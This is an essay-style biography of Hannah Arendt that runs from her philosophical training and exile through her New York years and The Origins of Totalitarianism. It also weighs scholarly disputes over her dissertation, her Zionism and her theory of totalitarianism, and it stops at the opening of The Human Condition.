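# Hannah Arendt: from philosophy in Heidelberg to political theory in America

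## From philosophy student to refugee, 1906–1941

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-Jewish thinker who trained as a philosopher, fled the Nazis in 1933 and became a leading political theorist in the United States. She is known mainly for three books: *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), on the Nazi and Stalinist regimes; *The Human Condition* (1958), on labor, work and political action; and *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), on the trial of the Nazi official who organized the deportation of millions of Jews. She fits badly into the usual political camps, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* puts her closest to civic republicanism, the tradition that values citizens' participation in public affairs. She also refused to be called a philosopher. In *Conversation with Hannah Arendt* (1964), she told the German television interviewer Gaus, "In my opinion, I said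 goodbye to philosophy for good," though he replied that he would still call her a philosopher.

Arendt's first ambition had been philosophy, the field she later said goodbye to. She was born in Hannover and grew up in Königsberg, the East Prussian city where Immanuel Kant had spent almost his whole life. By her own account, she read Kant at fourteen, then Karl Jaspers's *Psychology of Worldviews*, then Kierkegaard, and never doubted afterwards that she would study philosophy. She told Gaus that she had needed to understand, and politics played no part in her choice.

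### Heidegger, Husserl and Jaspers

Arendt went to Marburg in 1924 to study with Martin Heidegger, who was nearly twice her age and the most talked-about philosopher in Germany. Her biographer Thomas Meyer says in the LMU interview *Life and work as a unified entity* (2023) that students did not understand Heidegger but had heard he was fascinating. In a tribute for his eightieth birthday, Arendt recalled encountering thinking there as a pure activity, a passion that did not depend on any hunger for knowledge. Heidegger believed that a long tradition had obscured the experiences from which philosophical concepts first arose. He taught Arendt to recover those experiences by taking old texts apart, and she later did the same with the Greek vocabulary of politics.

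Arendt studied under Heidegger while he was developing *Being and Time* (1927), his analysis of the conditions under which human existence has meaning. She left before it was published, but she had learned its method well enough to use it herself. They also had a brief love affair, which matters to her work mainly because it made the break of 1933 personal as well as intellectual.

After Marburg, Arendt spent one semester in Freiburg studying with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which describes things strictly as they appear in experience. This semester seems to have influenced her much less than Marburg had. When Gaus listed her professors in 1964, he omitted Husserl, and she did not add him.

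Arendt moved to Heidelberg to work with Jaspers in the spring of 1926, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though Meyer has put the move in 1927–28. Heidegger and Jaspers, who were very different teachers, were the two leading figures of what she would call Existenz philosophy, the German philosophy of the 1920s that starts from how a person lives and chooses rather than from abstract knowledge. Jaspers gave Arendt less a method than an example of how to talk to people. She told Gaus that he spoke with unreserved trust, and that his idea of freedom joined to reason had been foreign to her even after she read Kant. She had grown up without a father, and said that if anyone had managed to raise her to be reasonable, it was Jaspers. He called their exchanges "loving strife". Philosophy in this sense needs at least two people, and it is probably the part of her student education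 that carried over most easily into politics.

### The dissertation on Augustine

Arendt wrote her doctoral dissertation under Jaspers on the concept of love in Augustine, the North African bishop and church father. She received her doctorate in 1928 and published the dissertation in 1929 as *Der Liebesbegriff bei Augustin*, a ninety-page book. The Library of Congress, which holds her papers, gives these dates, but the Stanford Encyclopedia has her completing the dissertation in 1929. According to *Zurück auf Los* (Ludz 2021), a review of a new German edition, the published text was a version she revised after passing her examination, which explains most of the discrepancy.

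Her subject was how the commandment to love God with all one's heart fits with the commandment to love one's neighbor as oneself. If loving God means turning away from the world, it is unclear why the neighbor should still matter. Arendt took it for granted that Augustine thought the neighbor did matter. According to *Arendt's Augustine* (Tsao, 2010), she asked which of his concepts could explain why. She found several that did not fit together, and tried them in turn.

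She began with love as craving, which is always directed at the future. To love something is to want it, and people who get what they want start to fear losing it. Everything in the world perishes, so the fear never ends. Augustine called the craving for worldly things *cupiditas* and the craving for God *caritas*, and he preferred *caritas* because God is the one thing nobody can lose.

An essay in *Purple Brains* describes an incongruity Arendt saw here: craving reaches toward a future, but eternal life is a present that has no future. The believer has to let go of perishable things and forget the present for the sake of what is to come, and so he loses his connection to the people and things God created. Both his neighbor and his own self are reduced to minor parts of the order of the universe.

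A person who wants to be happy must already have some notion of what happiness is. Augustine located this knowledge in memory, and traced memory back to the Creator from whom the person came. Love of the Creator is therefore directed toward the past. It also changes how the world appears. People going about their daily business see the world as a stock of useful things that offers no security against death, but when they consider its origin, they see it as God's creation, made for God's purposes rather than theirs.

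This frees the believer from craving, but it isolates him. Augustine wrote in the *Confessions* that when he searched his own memory, he found he had become a problem to himself that he could not solve. If only God can understand who I am, it is hard to see how another person could be close to me. McKenna, in *Augustine Revisited*, a review of the English edition, describes the remaining love of neighbor as detached and conditional, because I love him for the sake of my relationship with God. It seems to make little difference which neighbor he is.

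Arendt resolved the problem by turning from metaphysics to history. In Augustine's view, all human beings descend from Adam and inherit his sin, but Christ's sacrifice has opened salvation to them all, so anyone may become a citizen of the Heavenly City. My neighbor is thus my equal in the sense that he is in the same predicament as I am, for the same reason. I owe him attention because his conduct may give me a model to follow or remind me of what I used to be, and mine may do the same for him.

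The Stanford Encyclopedia finds in Arendt's dissertation the question that runs through all her later work, of how people can live together in a common world. McKenna holds that in 1929 Arendt had no interest in politics at all. The two views are closer than they look. Arendt was asking about other people, which Augustine's two main lines of thought did not require her to do. But the fellowship she arrived at is one of sinners who struggle against the world and do not debate, legislate or found anything.

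Arendt's later theory of freedom depends on natality, the fact that each birth brings a newcomer able to begin something unforeseen. She liked to support it with a line from Augustine's *City of God*: "that there be a beginning, man was created". Many readers have found this idea in her dissertation because the word "natality" appears, along with the Augustine line, in *Love and Saint Augustine*, the English edition that Joanna Vecchiarelli Scott and Judith Chelius Stark published in 1996. An editor had traced natality back to the German text of 1929, but Ludz (2008) points out in *Zwei neue Ausgaben von Hannah Arendts Dissertationsschrift* that neither the word nor the line is there.

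Scott and Stark worked from an English translation that E. B. Ashton had made in the early 1960s and that Arendt had partly rewritten. Their edition marks which sections she changed. By McKenna's count, she rewrote about fifty-five pages, covering Part I and some of Part II, and left a later stretch of forty-seven largely unchanged. Then she gave up, although she had a contract and, according to Tsao, forfeited a payment by stopping. McKenna guesses that she saw it was not working, because Augustine, as she had read him, regarded the world as a desert and by the 1960s she did not. Augustine's sentence also gave her case little support, because in context it is about God's creation of the first man, not a human capacity to begin. The textual evidence counts against Scott and Stark's view that the dissertation is the key to her later writings, at least as far as natality is concerned.

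### Assimilation and the life of Rahel Varnhagen

It is harder to say when Arendt turned to politics. Meyer, who edited a German edition of her dissertation in 2021, already sees a political author in her 1930 newspaper article on Augustine and Protestantism. Ludz is not persuaded, noting that this claim relies on a rather idiosyncratic idea of politics and contradicts what little Arendt said about those years. A friendship is a better starting point for tracing her turn to politics.

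Kurt Blumenfeld, president of the Zionist Federation of Germany, had known Arendt's grandfather. She met him again as a student, when her friend Hans Jonas talked her into attending his lecture in Heidelberg. According to Berkowitz's *The Knife's Edge* (2026), Blumenfeld persuaded her that assimilation was impossible. Assimilation meant European Jews trying to win acceptance by giving up, or making private, what marked them as Jews. German Jews who tried it presented themselves as Germans of the Jewish faith. Blumenfeld objected that this let other people decide whether they belonged, and antisemites still saw them as Jews however they described themselves. Arendt came to think that Jewish politics had produced only two answers to modern antisemitism, assimilation and Zionism, and in the early 1930s only Zionism offered a way to fight back. She never fully accepted Zionism, and she broke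 with its mainstream in the 1940s.

Around 1930 she began a book that used one woman's life to test the case against assimilation. Rahel Varnhagen (1771–1833) was a Jewish writer in Berlin whose salon brought together many literary figures of the Romantic period. She converted to Christianity and married a non-Jewish diplomat, but never felt that she had escaped her Jewish birth. Arendt worked from Varnhagen's unpublished letters in the Prussian State Library. She took an unusual approach for a biographer, explaining in the preface to *Rahel Varnhagen* (1958) that she wanted to tell the story as Rahel might have told it herself, without claiming to know more than Rahel knew.

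The letters gave Arendt material that earlier biographers had missed. Rahel Varnhagen's husband had published a heavily edited selection after her death, and Arendt noticed that nearly all his changes made Rahel's friends look less Jewish and more aristocratic. He changed the name of the Jewish salon hostess Henriette Herz, for example, to "Frau von B." His edits continued Rahel's assimilation after she died. The collection also held a hundred letters from Rahel to her friend Pauline Wiesel, the mistress of a Prussian prince, but he had prepared only sixteen for publication.

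Arendt also criticized Rahel Varnhagen, who tried to let life fall on her like rain and to turn whatever happened into a story about her destiny. Someone who lives like that, Arendt wrote, "could neither choose nor act". This remark may reflect her political theory of the 1950s, since she wrote the preface in that decade, shortly before *The Human Condition* appeared. But she was criticizing a gifted person who attended to her inner life and left the world unchanged, and the same criticism could fairly be made of the education Arendt had just received when she began the book.

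Arendt admitted that the book has limits as an argument that assimilation had failed. It examines how assimilation shaped a single life, not the general history of German Jewry. The case of one unhappy salon hostess cannot show that assimilation was bound to fail, but it does show how a talented and well-connected woman experienced the pressure to assimilate.

Arendt's alternative to assimilation was the conscious pariah, a Jew who accepts being an outsider and acts politically as one. She took the term from Bernard Lazare, a French Jewish writer of the Dreyfus years. She later placed Varnhagen in a "hidden tradition" of such outsiders, along with Lazare, Heinrich Heine and Franz Kafka, as Benjamin Moser recounts in *The Conscious Pariah* (Lapham's Quarterly, 2026). Varnhagen seems an awkward fit, because although she was certainly an outsider, by Arendt's own account she did not act politically.

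### Arrest and exile

Arendt turned to political work within months of Hitler's taking power, shocked by the wave of illegal arrests that followed the Reichstag fire of 27 February 1933. Blumenfeld asked her to help the Zionist organization by collecting evidence of antisemitism "from below", in German society and not only in the government's decrees. She did the research in the Prussian State Library, which also held the Varnhagen papers. The Gestapo arrested her that summer.

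Berkowitz reports that the police questioned her for eight days. She later said that she had made friends with the arresting officer, who had just moved from the criminal police, and he let her go. According to Literary Hub's *Woman, Jew, Intellectual*, the police also picked up her mother and released both women the same day. Eight days is the more common version, and it is consistent with the "several days" given in the We Refugees Archive's *Hannah Arendt about her 1933 and the circumstances of her escape*. Either way, she understood that she would not be so lucky twice. She and her mother crossed the border illegally and travelled through Prague and Geneva, and by October she was in Paris.

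It is still unclear whether Arendt took the Varnhagen manuscript with her when she left Germany. Cutting-Gray (1991), in *Hannah Arendt's Rahel Varnhagen*, says that she carried it out. Robert Zaretsky, in The American Scholar's *Hidden Truths* (2026), a review of Meyer's biography, says that she left it behind in her haste. In her preface, Arendt says only that she had finished everything except the last two chapters when she left. She completed the book in Paris in 1938, so a copy must have reached her somehow. Both accounts could even be true if she left the typescript in Berlin and someone sent it on.

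Arendt broke with philosophy in the same months. Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and other intellectuals she knew also came to terms with the new regime. In her 1964 interview with Gaus, she said that her friends' conduct had troubled her personally, since one expected nothing better of enemies. She left Germany determined, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Eight Rather Happy Years*, never again to touch "any kind of intellectual history". She did not keep to this, because her Varnhagen book is intellectual history. In 1933 she was acting on anger and a rule she often repeated, that a person attacked as a Jew must defend herself as a Jew. Only later did she have a general theory that nearly all philosophers since Plato, with Kant as an exception, had been hostile to politics. By the time of the Gaus interview she held this theory and wanted to look at politics with eyes that philosophy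 had not clouded.

### Paris, Youth Aliyah and the 1935 journey

In Paris, Arendt had no passport and could not get a work permit. Partly by exaggerating her almost nonexistent clerical skills, she still found a job at Agriculture et Artisanat, a French-Jewish organization that trained Jewish refugees in farming and crafts. She also supervised the charitable donations of Baroness Germaine de Rothschild. According to the Library of Congress's chronology, she was secretary general of the Paris office of Youth Aliyah from 1935 to 1939. Youth Aliyah took Jewish children and teenagers to settlements in Palestine and gave them up to two years of schooling and farm training. In 1938 and 1939 she also worked to get Jewish children out of Austria and Czechoslovakia.

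In 1935 she accompanied a dozen teenagers to Palestine and stayed for two months to organize further transfers. In a report that year, she urged help for Jewish youth before it was too late and mentioned the "perennial suggestion" of solving the Jewish question by killing all the Jews. Zaretsky reads this as grimly prescient, and perhaps it was, but "perennial" suggests that she was referring to an old threat more than making a forecast. In her preface to the Varnhagen book, she also denied having foreseen, when she wrote the book, how far the killing would go.

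The total number of children she helped is uncertain, and the only firm figure is the dozen on the 1935 journey. Arendt herself described the young immigrants as "admittedly, not a great many", a phrase Glenn Altschuler quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *New biography reexamines the mind of Jewish historian Hannah Arendt* (2026). That is some reason to be wary of high estimates. The work was still not trivial, since each departure required permits, money and a place at the destination.

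Much of this detail comes from Meyer's *Hannah Arendt: A Life of the Mind*, which appeared in German in 2023 and in Shelley Frisch's English translation in August 2026. Arendt's own papers are sparse before the mid-1940s because she had to leave two countries in a hurry. Meyer used other archives to piece together her years in Paris from dozens of telegrams, memos, letters and postcards that nobody had examined. He also corrected some legends. Arendt met Albert Camus in America, for instance, not in the cafés of Paris.

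Meyer argues, in Altschuler's summary, that Arendt tried to get beyond a philosophy preoccupied with itself by embracing politics, and that she moved from thought to action and only then back to thought. The evidence from Paris supports the first half well. For about six years her main occupation was moving people across borders, and she was good at it. But her life didn't follow the sequence so neatly. In the same years she was finishing a book about a Romantic salon hostess, which she had begun in Berlin before she had done much political work. Events seem to have changed what she thought about and taken up most of her day, without ever quite stopping her thinking.

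Reviewers have admired the research more than the book. Altschuler complains that Meyer doesn't assess Arendt's writings in detail, a serious gap in a biography whose thesis is about thought. Kirkus Reviews (2026) finds the story overloaded with minor figures, and Neumann (2024), in *Emergency thinking*, found the German edition thorough but unwieldy and slow. One critic excerpted on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, notes that the 1933 arrest gets only one full paragraph. Meyer gives the most space to what the new documents cover, so the space he gives an event is a poor guide to how much it mattered to Arendt.

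### Gurs and Lisbon

Arendt's first marriage, to the writer Günther Stern, ended in 1937. Germany took away her citizenship the same year, formally making her stateless, though she had had no government bound to protect her rights since her flight. The Paris office of Youth Aliyah wound down as war approached, and in January 1940 she married Heinrich Blücher, a communist exile from Berlin. In May 1940, as the German army advanced, the French ordered German refugees to report for internment, and they treated Arendt as a German even though she had lost her citizenship. She spent a week with many other women in a Paris stadium and then about four weeks as an "enemy alien" at Gurs, a camp in the south of France.

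France collapsed in June, and for a few days nobody was properly in charge at Gurs. According to Arendt's account in *Hannah Arendt on fleeing from the internment camp* (We Refugees Archive), about 200 of the 7,000 women walked out. They expected the French to hand the camp over to the Germans, which did happen, but years later than Arendt had predicted. The rest stayed, and once order returned, escape was almost impossible.

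She spent that summer in Montauban. Her closest friend in Paris, the critic Walter Benjamin, gave her the manuscript of his last work, *On the Concept of History*, and killed himself days later at the Spanish border when he could not cross. Arendt and Blücher reached Lisbon. Two Jewish aid agencies, the Joint Distribution Committee and HICEM, got them onto a ship sooner than they had expected, and they landed in New York in May 1941. She was thirty-four and had been learning English for about a year.

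## New York, Jewish organizations and The Origins of Totalitarianism, 1941–1953

For eleven years after she arrived in New York, Arendt earned her living in Jewish journalism, publishing and administration. The Library of Congress lists her as a journalist until 1945, research director of the Conference on Jewish Relations from 1944 to 1946, chief editor at Schocken Books from 1946 to 1948, and executive director of Jewish Cultural Reconstruction from 1949 to 1952. She wrote *The Origins of Totalitarianism* while doing these jobs, and some of its arguments began as newspaper commentary on Jewish politics.

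### The Jewish army and "We Refugees"

Arendt's first regular outlet was *Aufbau*, a German-language newspaper in Manhattan. In November 1941 she used it to call for an independent Jewish army to fight Hitler. She argued that nobody could help the Jews if they did not help themselves, and that people learn self-defense only by answering the threat they face. Jacobson (2013), in *Why did Hannah Arendt Reject the Partition of Palestine?*, finds this puzzling because it lets the antisemite set the terms of the reply, whereas people usually defend their rights on principles that existed before the attack. But Arendt's argument was mainly political, so the objection is less serious than it would be against a legal one. She thought that Jews who had fought as Jews could make demands after the war, and that without an army they would have to rely on other people's promises.

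Arendt was already writing about stateless people in these columns. That November she wrote that refugees like herself stood outside the law, tolerated everywhere but with no right to live anywhere, and she doubted that naturalization could fix this.

The Jewish army Arendt wanted was never formed. The Jewish Agency, which represented the Zionist movement in Palestine, instead backed a Jewish brigade within the British forces. By February 1943 the Revisionists, Zionism's militant nationalist wing, had taken over the American committee for a Jewish army. Arendt called their underground force in Palestine fascist.

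In January 1943 Arendt published "We Refugees", a bitterly comic essay in English, in the *Menorah Journal*, an American Jewish magazine. One of its characters, Mr. Cohn, was a German super-patriot in Berlin, then a Czech patriot in Prague and an Austrian one in Vienna. When he reached Paris, he started to claim the ancient Gauls as his ancestors. Arendt also described refugees who made optimistic speeches about their new lives and then killed themselves. The essay updated her case against assimilation. Rahel Varnhagen had failed to win acceptance in society, whereas Mr. Cohn could be expelled from any country he learned to love. Arendt preferred the conscious pariahs, the few who admitted to being refugees and Jews. She called them the vanguard of their peoples, because Hitler had outlawed the Jews first and other European nations soon afterwards.

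### "Zionism Reconsidered"

After the campaign for a Jewish army failed, Arendt turned to Zionist aims in Palestine. In October 1944 American Zionists met in Atlantic City and unanimously demanded a Jewish commonwealth in all of Palestine. Their resolution did not mention the Arab majority. In *Zionism Reconsidered*, Arendt (1945) called the resolution the final victory of the Revisionist program. She wrote that it left Arabs to choose between emigration and second-class citizenship, and that it was a deadly blow to the Jewish parties in Palestine that had worked for an understanding with them.

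Her main argument was that a small Jewish state with hostile neighbors would need a distant great power to protect it, so it would not really be sovereign. She expected its neighbors to see Jews as that power's agents, which would lead to a new antisemitism. Even removing every Arab from Palestine would not change this, she argued, because the surrounding Arab states would remain. She also thought the nation-state was failing in Europe, where it had neither protected nations nor coped with mixed populations. She saw empires and federations as the alternatives, and thought a federation would give small peoples a reasonably fair chance of survival.

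In a passage she cut from her 1944 typescript, Arendt claimed that popular hatred of Jews had faded as a major political passion in western and central Europe, even in Germany, and that governments had organized the killing without needing it. In print she kept the more cautious part of the argument, that concerted government action had replaced the popular outburst Zionists expected and that antisemitism had become a weapon of imperialism. She developed this argument in the first two parts of *Origins*.

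Scholars disagree about what she wanted instead of a Jewish state. Jacobson says she campaigned for a binational state of Jews and Arabs within a regional federation. According to *From Federalism to Binationalism* (2015), she opposed a binational state throughout the war, wanted Palestine to join a federation of more than two peoples, and accepted binationalism only in 1948, to try to prevent partition. The 1945 essay fits the second account better, because near the end Arendt treats both a binational state and a Jewish commonwealth as arrangements that an agreement with the Arabs might conceivably have produced.

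She expected to lose friends over the essay. Her friend Gershom Scholem, the Jerusalem historian of Jewish mysticism, had called her "an extraordinary Zionist" in 1941. Jewish Review of Books' *Between New York and Jerusalem* quotes his reply of January 1946, in which he accused her of arguing on anti-Zionist grounds and mixing together all the old charges against the movement. She had attacked the agreement with Nazi Germany that let German Jews transfer to Palestine, and he replied that he regretted only that it had not saved more people.

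Scholem's best point was that the Arabs had accepted no solution, federal or binational, that came with Jewish immigration. He had belonged to a binationalist group himself. Arendt's federation needed partners, and she could not name any. She answered in April that she had nothing against nationalism, only against organizing nations into states, which could easily turn them into a "race-horde". Her answer warned about the course he favored but did not make a federation any more achievable.

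Blumenfeld, who had brought her to Zionism, also took the essay badly, but their friendship recovered. By 1957 she was writing to him to make fun of Scholem's self-importance.

### Recovering looted books

Arendt and Scholem still worked well together because both wanted to rescue what the Nazis had stolen from Jewish libraries and synagogues. At the Conference on Jewish Relations, her research team had compiled lists of what Jewish collections in Europe held before the war. The historian Salo Baron founded Jewish Cultural Reconstruction in 1947, and in February 1949 the American authorities made it trustee for heirless Jewish cultural property in their zone of Germany.

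The organization recovered several hundred thousand books, though the counts vary. JTA's *Over 250,000 Volumes of Judaica Looted by Nazi Were Shipped Out* reports Baron's announcement that more than 250,000 volumes and 10,000 ceremonial objects had left Germany in a single year. Gallas writes in *Jewish cultural assets in the postwar period* that the trusteeship made more than half a million heirless artifacts available. According to the archive guide AIM25, about 85 percent of the books went to Israel and the United States, 8 percent to western Europe and the rest elsewhere. Israel also received 1,000 Torah scrolls and 4,000 ritual objects.

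*Field Report No. 3* (Starr, 1948) described an official inventory in Vienna of about 1,000 confiscated synagogue and museum items, none of which had been recovered. In October 1949 Arendt's colleague E. G. Lowenthal reported from Wiesbaden that some 45,000 books there bore the names of about 16,000 private owners. Only a negligible number had valid claims.

Arendt arrived in Wiesbaden at the end of November 1949 and spent four months in Germany. She first worked on a gap in the restitution law, which required libraries to report confiscated property only if it was worth more than 1,000 marks. Most looted Jewish books fell below the limit because they were scattered in small lots. In her Field Report No. 12, she described going from librarians to officials to seek a decree requiring libraries to report all confiscated property, whatever its value. The head of the German librarians' association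 promised to appeal to his members but told her he did not want to rely on voluntary cooperation alone. She drafted a memorandum for the state education ministers, who were to meet in February. Herman (2008), in *Hashavat Avedah*, a history of the organization, finds that it eventually obtained decrees from the states in the American zone, but never a federal law.

Her work also brought her into conflict with the Jewish communities that were re-forming in Germany. They saw themselves as heirs to the prewar communities and wanted the books to stay, but Arendt thought their legal claims dubious. In *Field Report No. 18*, Arendt (1950) warned that valuable collections might be dispersed or sold, and so be lost to Jewish scholars. Her fear was reasonable because the communities were small and poor, but she also assumed that Jewish life in Germany was over, and some of the people she was dealing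 with in Hamburg had stayed to prove that it was not.

The trip gave her material for an article in *Commentary*, in which she described Germans who treated well-established facts as matters of opinion. She also met Heidegger for the first time since the war. She had kept writing about philosophy while working in other fields. Four years earlier, in "What Is Existenz Philosophy?", she had criticized Heidegger for a philosophy of the isolated self and praised Jaspers for making communication central.

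### Antisemitism and imperialism as elements

*The Origins of Totalitarianism* came out in 1951 in three parts, on antisemitism, imperialism and totalitarianism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arendt was looking for elements that "crystallized" into totalitarianism. She did not present antisemitism and imperialism as its causes. Each element had its own history and might have led to something else. A historian could only tell afterward which ones had come together. The German title, *Elements and Origins of Total Domination*, fits this method better than the English one.

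Arendt began the part on antisemitism with the puzzle of why a small and fairly powerless people became the center of Nazi ideology. She argued that Jewish bankers had financed European states in return for protection, then lost this role in the late nineteenth century but kept their wealth. She took from Tocqueville the idea that people hate the rich most when wealth no longer comes with any visible function. In her account, groups that had quarreled with the state turned on the Jews as its supposed secret masters. The historian Bernard Wasserstein objected in 2009 that she had relied on antisemitic and Nazi writers as authorities. The charge is awkward for this part of the book because Arendt explains antisemitism partly by the conduct of Jews.

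In the part of *The Origins of Totalitarianism* on imperialism, Arendt traced overseas expansion to capital that could find no profitable use at home. People who could find no place at home went abroad with it. In Africa and Asia, Europeans learned to rule by race and administrative decree, without the consent or law that limited governments in Europe. The pan-German and pan-Slav movements applied the same ideas within Europe. Expansion for its own sake then undermined the nation-state, which needs borders and a people who agree to its laws.

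### The right to have rights

Arendt ended the part on imperialism by discussing stateless people. After the First World War, new borders, civil wars and mass denationalization left millions of people without a government. The French Revolution had declared the rights of man inalienable and so independent of any government, but it had also relied on the nation to guarantee them. Few people noticed the contradiction while nearly everyone belonged to a nation. Once large numbers of people could claim rights only as human beings, no court or police force considered itself obliged to protect them.

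Arendt proposed testing whether someone has fallen outside the law by asking whether committing a crime would improve his position. A stateless man who has done nothing can be detained or expelled without trial. If he steals something, he gets a lawyer, a hearing and a sentence with an end date, like any citizen. He lacks membership in a community where his opinions count and his actions have consequences, rather than a particular right such as free speech. Arendt called this the "right to have rights". She observed that the Nazis first took away the Jews' legal status and found that no other country would claim them, and only then began killing them.

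Arendt had lived through much of this in France, and she wrote that the internment camp had become the only practical substitute for a homeland. She was still stateless when the book appeared. Some accounts date her American citizenship to 1950, but the Library of Congress gives 1951. Her experience probably explains why she noticed the problem early and why her examples are so concrete. Her argument rests on the treaties and police practices of the interwar years, so readers can check it without knowing anything about her life.

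Arendt's argument is weaker on how to remedy statelessness. She thought that humanity as a whole should guarantee the right to belong somewhere, but she doubted that it could, since international law still worked through agreements between sovereign states. A world government might not help either, because a majority of mankind could vote to get rid of the rest. The only restoration of rights she could point to was a national one, the founding of Israel, which by her figures had made 700,000 to 800,000 Arabs stateless. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights included a right to a nationality but did not oblige any particular state to grant one.

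### Masses, propaganda and the shapeless state

Arendt argued that totalitarian movements recruited people whom war, inflation and unemployment had torn from their classes and parties. She called them "masses", and distinguished them from the "mob" of adventurers who supplied the leaders. The masses wanted consistency from propaganda because their own lives had stopped making sense. She therefore thought the ideal subject of a totalitarian regime was someone who could no longer tell fact from fiction, rather than a convinced Nazi or Communist.

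The regime then used organization to make the fiction true. Arendt's example was the claim that Moscow has the only subway in the world, which is a lie only until the Bolsheviks have the power to destroy all the others. Similarly, the Nazis preached against a Jewish world conspiracy and modeled their own movement on the conspiracy's supposed design.

She also rejected the idea that the totalitarian state was an efficient pyramid. Party and state offices duplicated each other and the hierarchy kept shifting, so nobody could be sure who was in charge. She thought this was deliberate, since fixed offices and rules would have given people something to rely on and limited the leader. The secret police stood above the confusion, and she considered their services extremely efficient.

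### The camps and radical evil

The secret police ran the camps, which Arendt considered the central institution of totalitarian rule and laboratories for testing the belief that everything is possible. She described a process of three steps, the first of which destroys the legal person. The police put people in the camps for what they are, regardless of what they have done, so innocence offers no protection.

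The second step destroys the moral person. Anonymous death makes martyrdom pointless, because nobody will know of it, and the guards arrange choices in which conscience is no use. Arendt took from Camus the example of a Greek mother whom the Nazis told to choose which of her three children they would kill. The last step destroys individuality, through the cattle cars, the shaved heads and calculated torture. It reduces a person to a bundle of reactions, no longer able to begin anything on their own.

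Kant had used the phrase "radical evil" for a human tendency to put self-interest before the moral law. Arendt adopted the phrase but thought Kant had explained such evil away by giving it an understandable motive. She thought greed, resentment and the desire for power did not account for the camps, which were often useless or even harmful to the war effort. Their purpose, as far as she could find one, was to make human beings superfluous, and the men who ran them considered themselves superfluous too. Her account describes what the evil did much better than it explains why anyone did it, and she later changed her mind about the term.

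### What historians keep and reject

Arendt's account of rival offices has held up best. From the 1960s the German historians Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen described the Nazi regime in detail as a tangle of competing agencies, though they saw less design in it than Arendt did. Her account of the stateless has also held up and now has more readers among lawyers and political theorists than it had in 1951.

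Arendt's theory that totalitarian movements draw on lonely, uprooted individuals has held up less well. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) compared 229 German towns and cities and found that people joined the Nazi Party faster where there were more clubs and associations, the opposite of what her theory predicts. The path from colonial rule to Nazism is still disputed. *Hannah Arendt's Ghosts* (Gerwarth and Malinowski, 2009) argues that other empires committed colonial massacres without anything like Nazism following at home. This is strong evidence against imperialism as a cause of Nazism, but weaker evidence against Arendt, who claimed only that imperialism supplied elements of it.

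The most damaging criticism concerns the Soviet Union. Antisemitism and overseas empire do little to explain Stalin, so the book's first two parts help explain only one of the two regimes discussed in the third. Arendt had planned a book about Nazism, and she told Jaspers in 1947 that she had to rewrite the last part because of what she had learned about Russia. She also had far less evidence about the Soviet Union, because the Allies had captured the Nazi records while the Soviet archives remained closed. She depended on defectors, survivors and official publications. The historian John Lukacs called her treatment of the Soviet Union superficial. Historians who used the archives after 1991 found that planners expected real economic output from the Gulag and that most prisoners came out alive, which fits poorly with Arendt's view of the camps as laboratories of total domination.

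She had allowed for some of this difference. In the book she compared internment camps for refugees and other unwanted people to Hades, Soviet labor camps to Purgatory and the Nazi camps to Hell. Gurs belonged in the first group. But the general theory in the third part of the book depends mostly on the Nazi camps.

### Voegelin and "Ideology and Terror"

The sharpest early criticism, which was about method, came from Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who had fled Vienna in 1938. He reviewed the book in *The Review of Politics* in January 1953. He admired much of it, but he thought totalitarianism really originated in a spiritual disease that went back to medieval sects, whose followers expected to achieve salvation in this world. He thought liberals suffered from a milder form of the disease. He also objected to Arendt's suggestion that totalitarian regimes were trying to transform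 human nature. He wrote that a thing's nature is by definition unchangeable, so the idea was a contradiction in terms.

Arendt replied in the same issue that she started from facts and events, whereas Voegelin started from intellectual affinities. She argued that two movements can share ideas without one being the origin of the other, and that his approach hid what was new about the camps. She conceded that her title was unfortunate, since the book did not really deal with "origins". She also defended her angry tone, arguing that describing the camps without indignation leaves out part of what they were, because they existed among human beings who could be outraged by them.

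Arendt answered that calling human nature unchangeable was little comfort if people could lose their freedom entirely. Voegelin was right about the word "nature", but this reply meets his point, because her claim had been about what people can still do after such treatment. Her answer about facts is less convincing, because *Origins* itself relies on many intellectual affinities, especially between colonial race thinking and Nazism.

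"Ideology and Terror", published in the same journal that July, partly corrected the imbalance between Germany and Russia and replaced the original conclusion in later editions. Arendt began with Montesquieu, who held that every form of government has both a structure and a principle that moves people to act, such as honor in a monarchy or fear in a tyranny. She argued that totalitarianism has terror as its structure but needs no principle of action, because it does not want people to act. A law of Nature or History is supposed to carry them along, and ideology prepares them to serve as executioners or victims.

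An ideology, in Arendt's sense, takes one premise, such as the struggle of races or classes, and deduces everything else from it, and experience cannot interrupt the deduction. She used this idea to explain why old Bolsheviks confessed to crimes they had not committed. If the Party is always right and History requires criminals to be punished, a loyal member who refuses to confess contradicts everything he has lived for. Lonely people are the most open to such logic because they have nobody to check their experience with.

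This account covers Hitler and Stalin equally well, partly because it contains little history. Arendt had opened her book with court bankers and the Dreyfus affair, but here she classifies forms of government, as philosophers had done since Plato. In the 1958 edition, the chapter ends with her favorite line from Augustine, which she used to support her idea of natality, and with the hope that no regime can prevent new beginnings.

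## The Human Condition and On Revolution, 1952–1963

Arendt knew that *The Origins of Totalitarianism* lacked an account of the Marxist background of Stalin's regime. In 1952 she won a Guggenheim fellowship to supply one in a study of "Totalitarian Elements in Marxism". In the fall of 1953 she lectured at Princeton on Karl Marx and the tradition of political thought. In April 1956 she gave another series, titled "Vita Activa", at the University of Chicago, and Marx was now one of many thinkers she discussed. She never wrote the Marx book, but the Chicago lectures became *The Human Condition*.

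Arendt had set out to find the roots of Stalinism, and her subject grew because of what she found. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) argued that political thinkers since Plato had treated politics as a kind of making, in which a ruler shapes a city as a carpenter shapes wood, and that Marx had inherited the mistake. A carpenter kills a tree to get wood and alone decides what it becomes. She thought that people who see politics this way have no good reason to avoid violence when others don't fit the plan. Her argument helps explain how a convinced Marxist could come to treat people as material. It does little to explain why this happened in Russia, or under Stalin, so the gap in her historical account remained.

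Universities were now inviting her for short stays. She taught at Berkeley in 1955, at Princeton in 1959, and later at Columbia and Wesleyan. At Princeton she was the first woman to hold the rank of full professor.

### Labor, work and action

Medieval philosophers used the term *vita activa*, the active life, for more or less everything that was not contemplation. Arendt observed that someone who needs quiet does not care what disturbs it. She thought this outlook had hidden large differences between human activities, and she divided the active life into labor, work and action.

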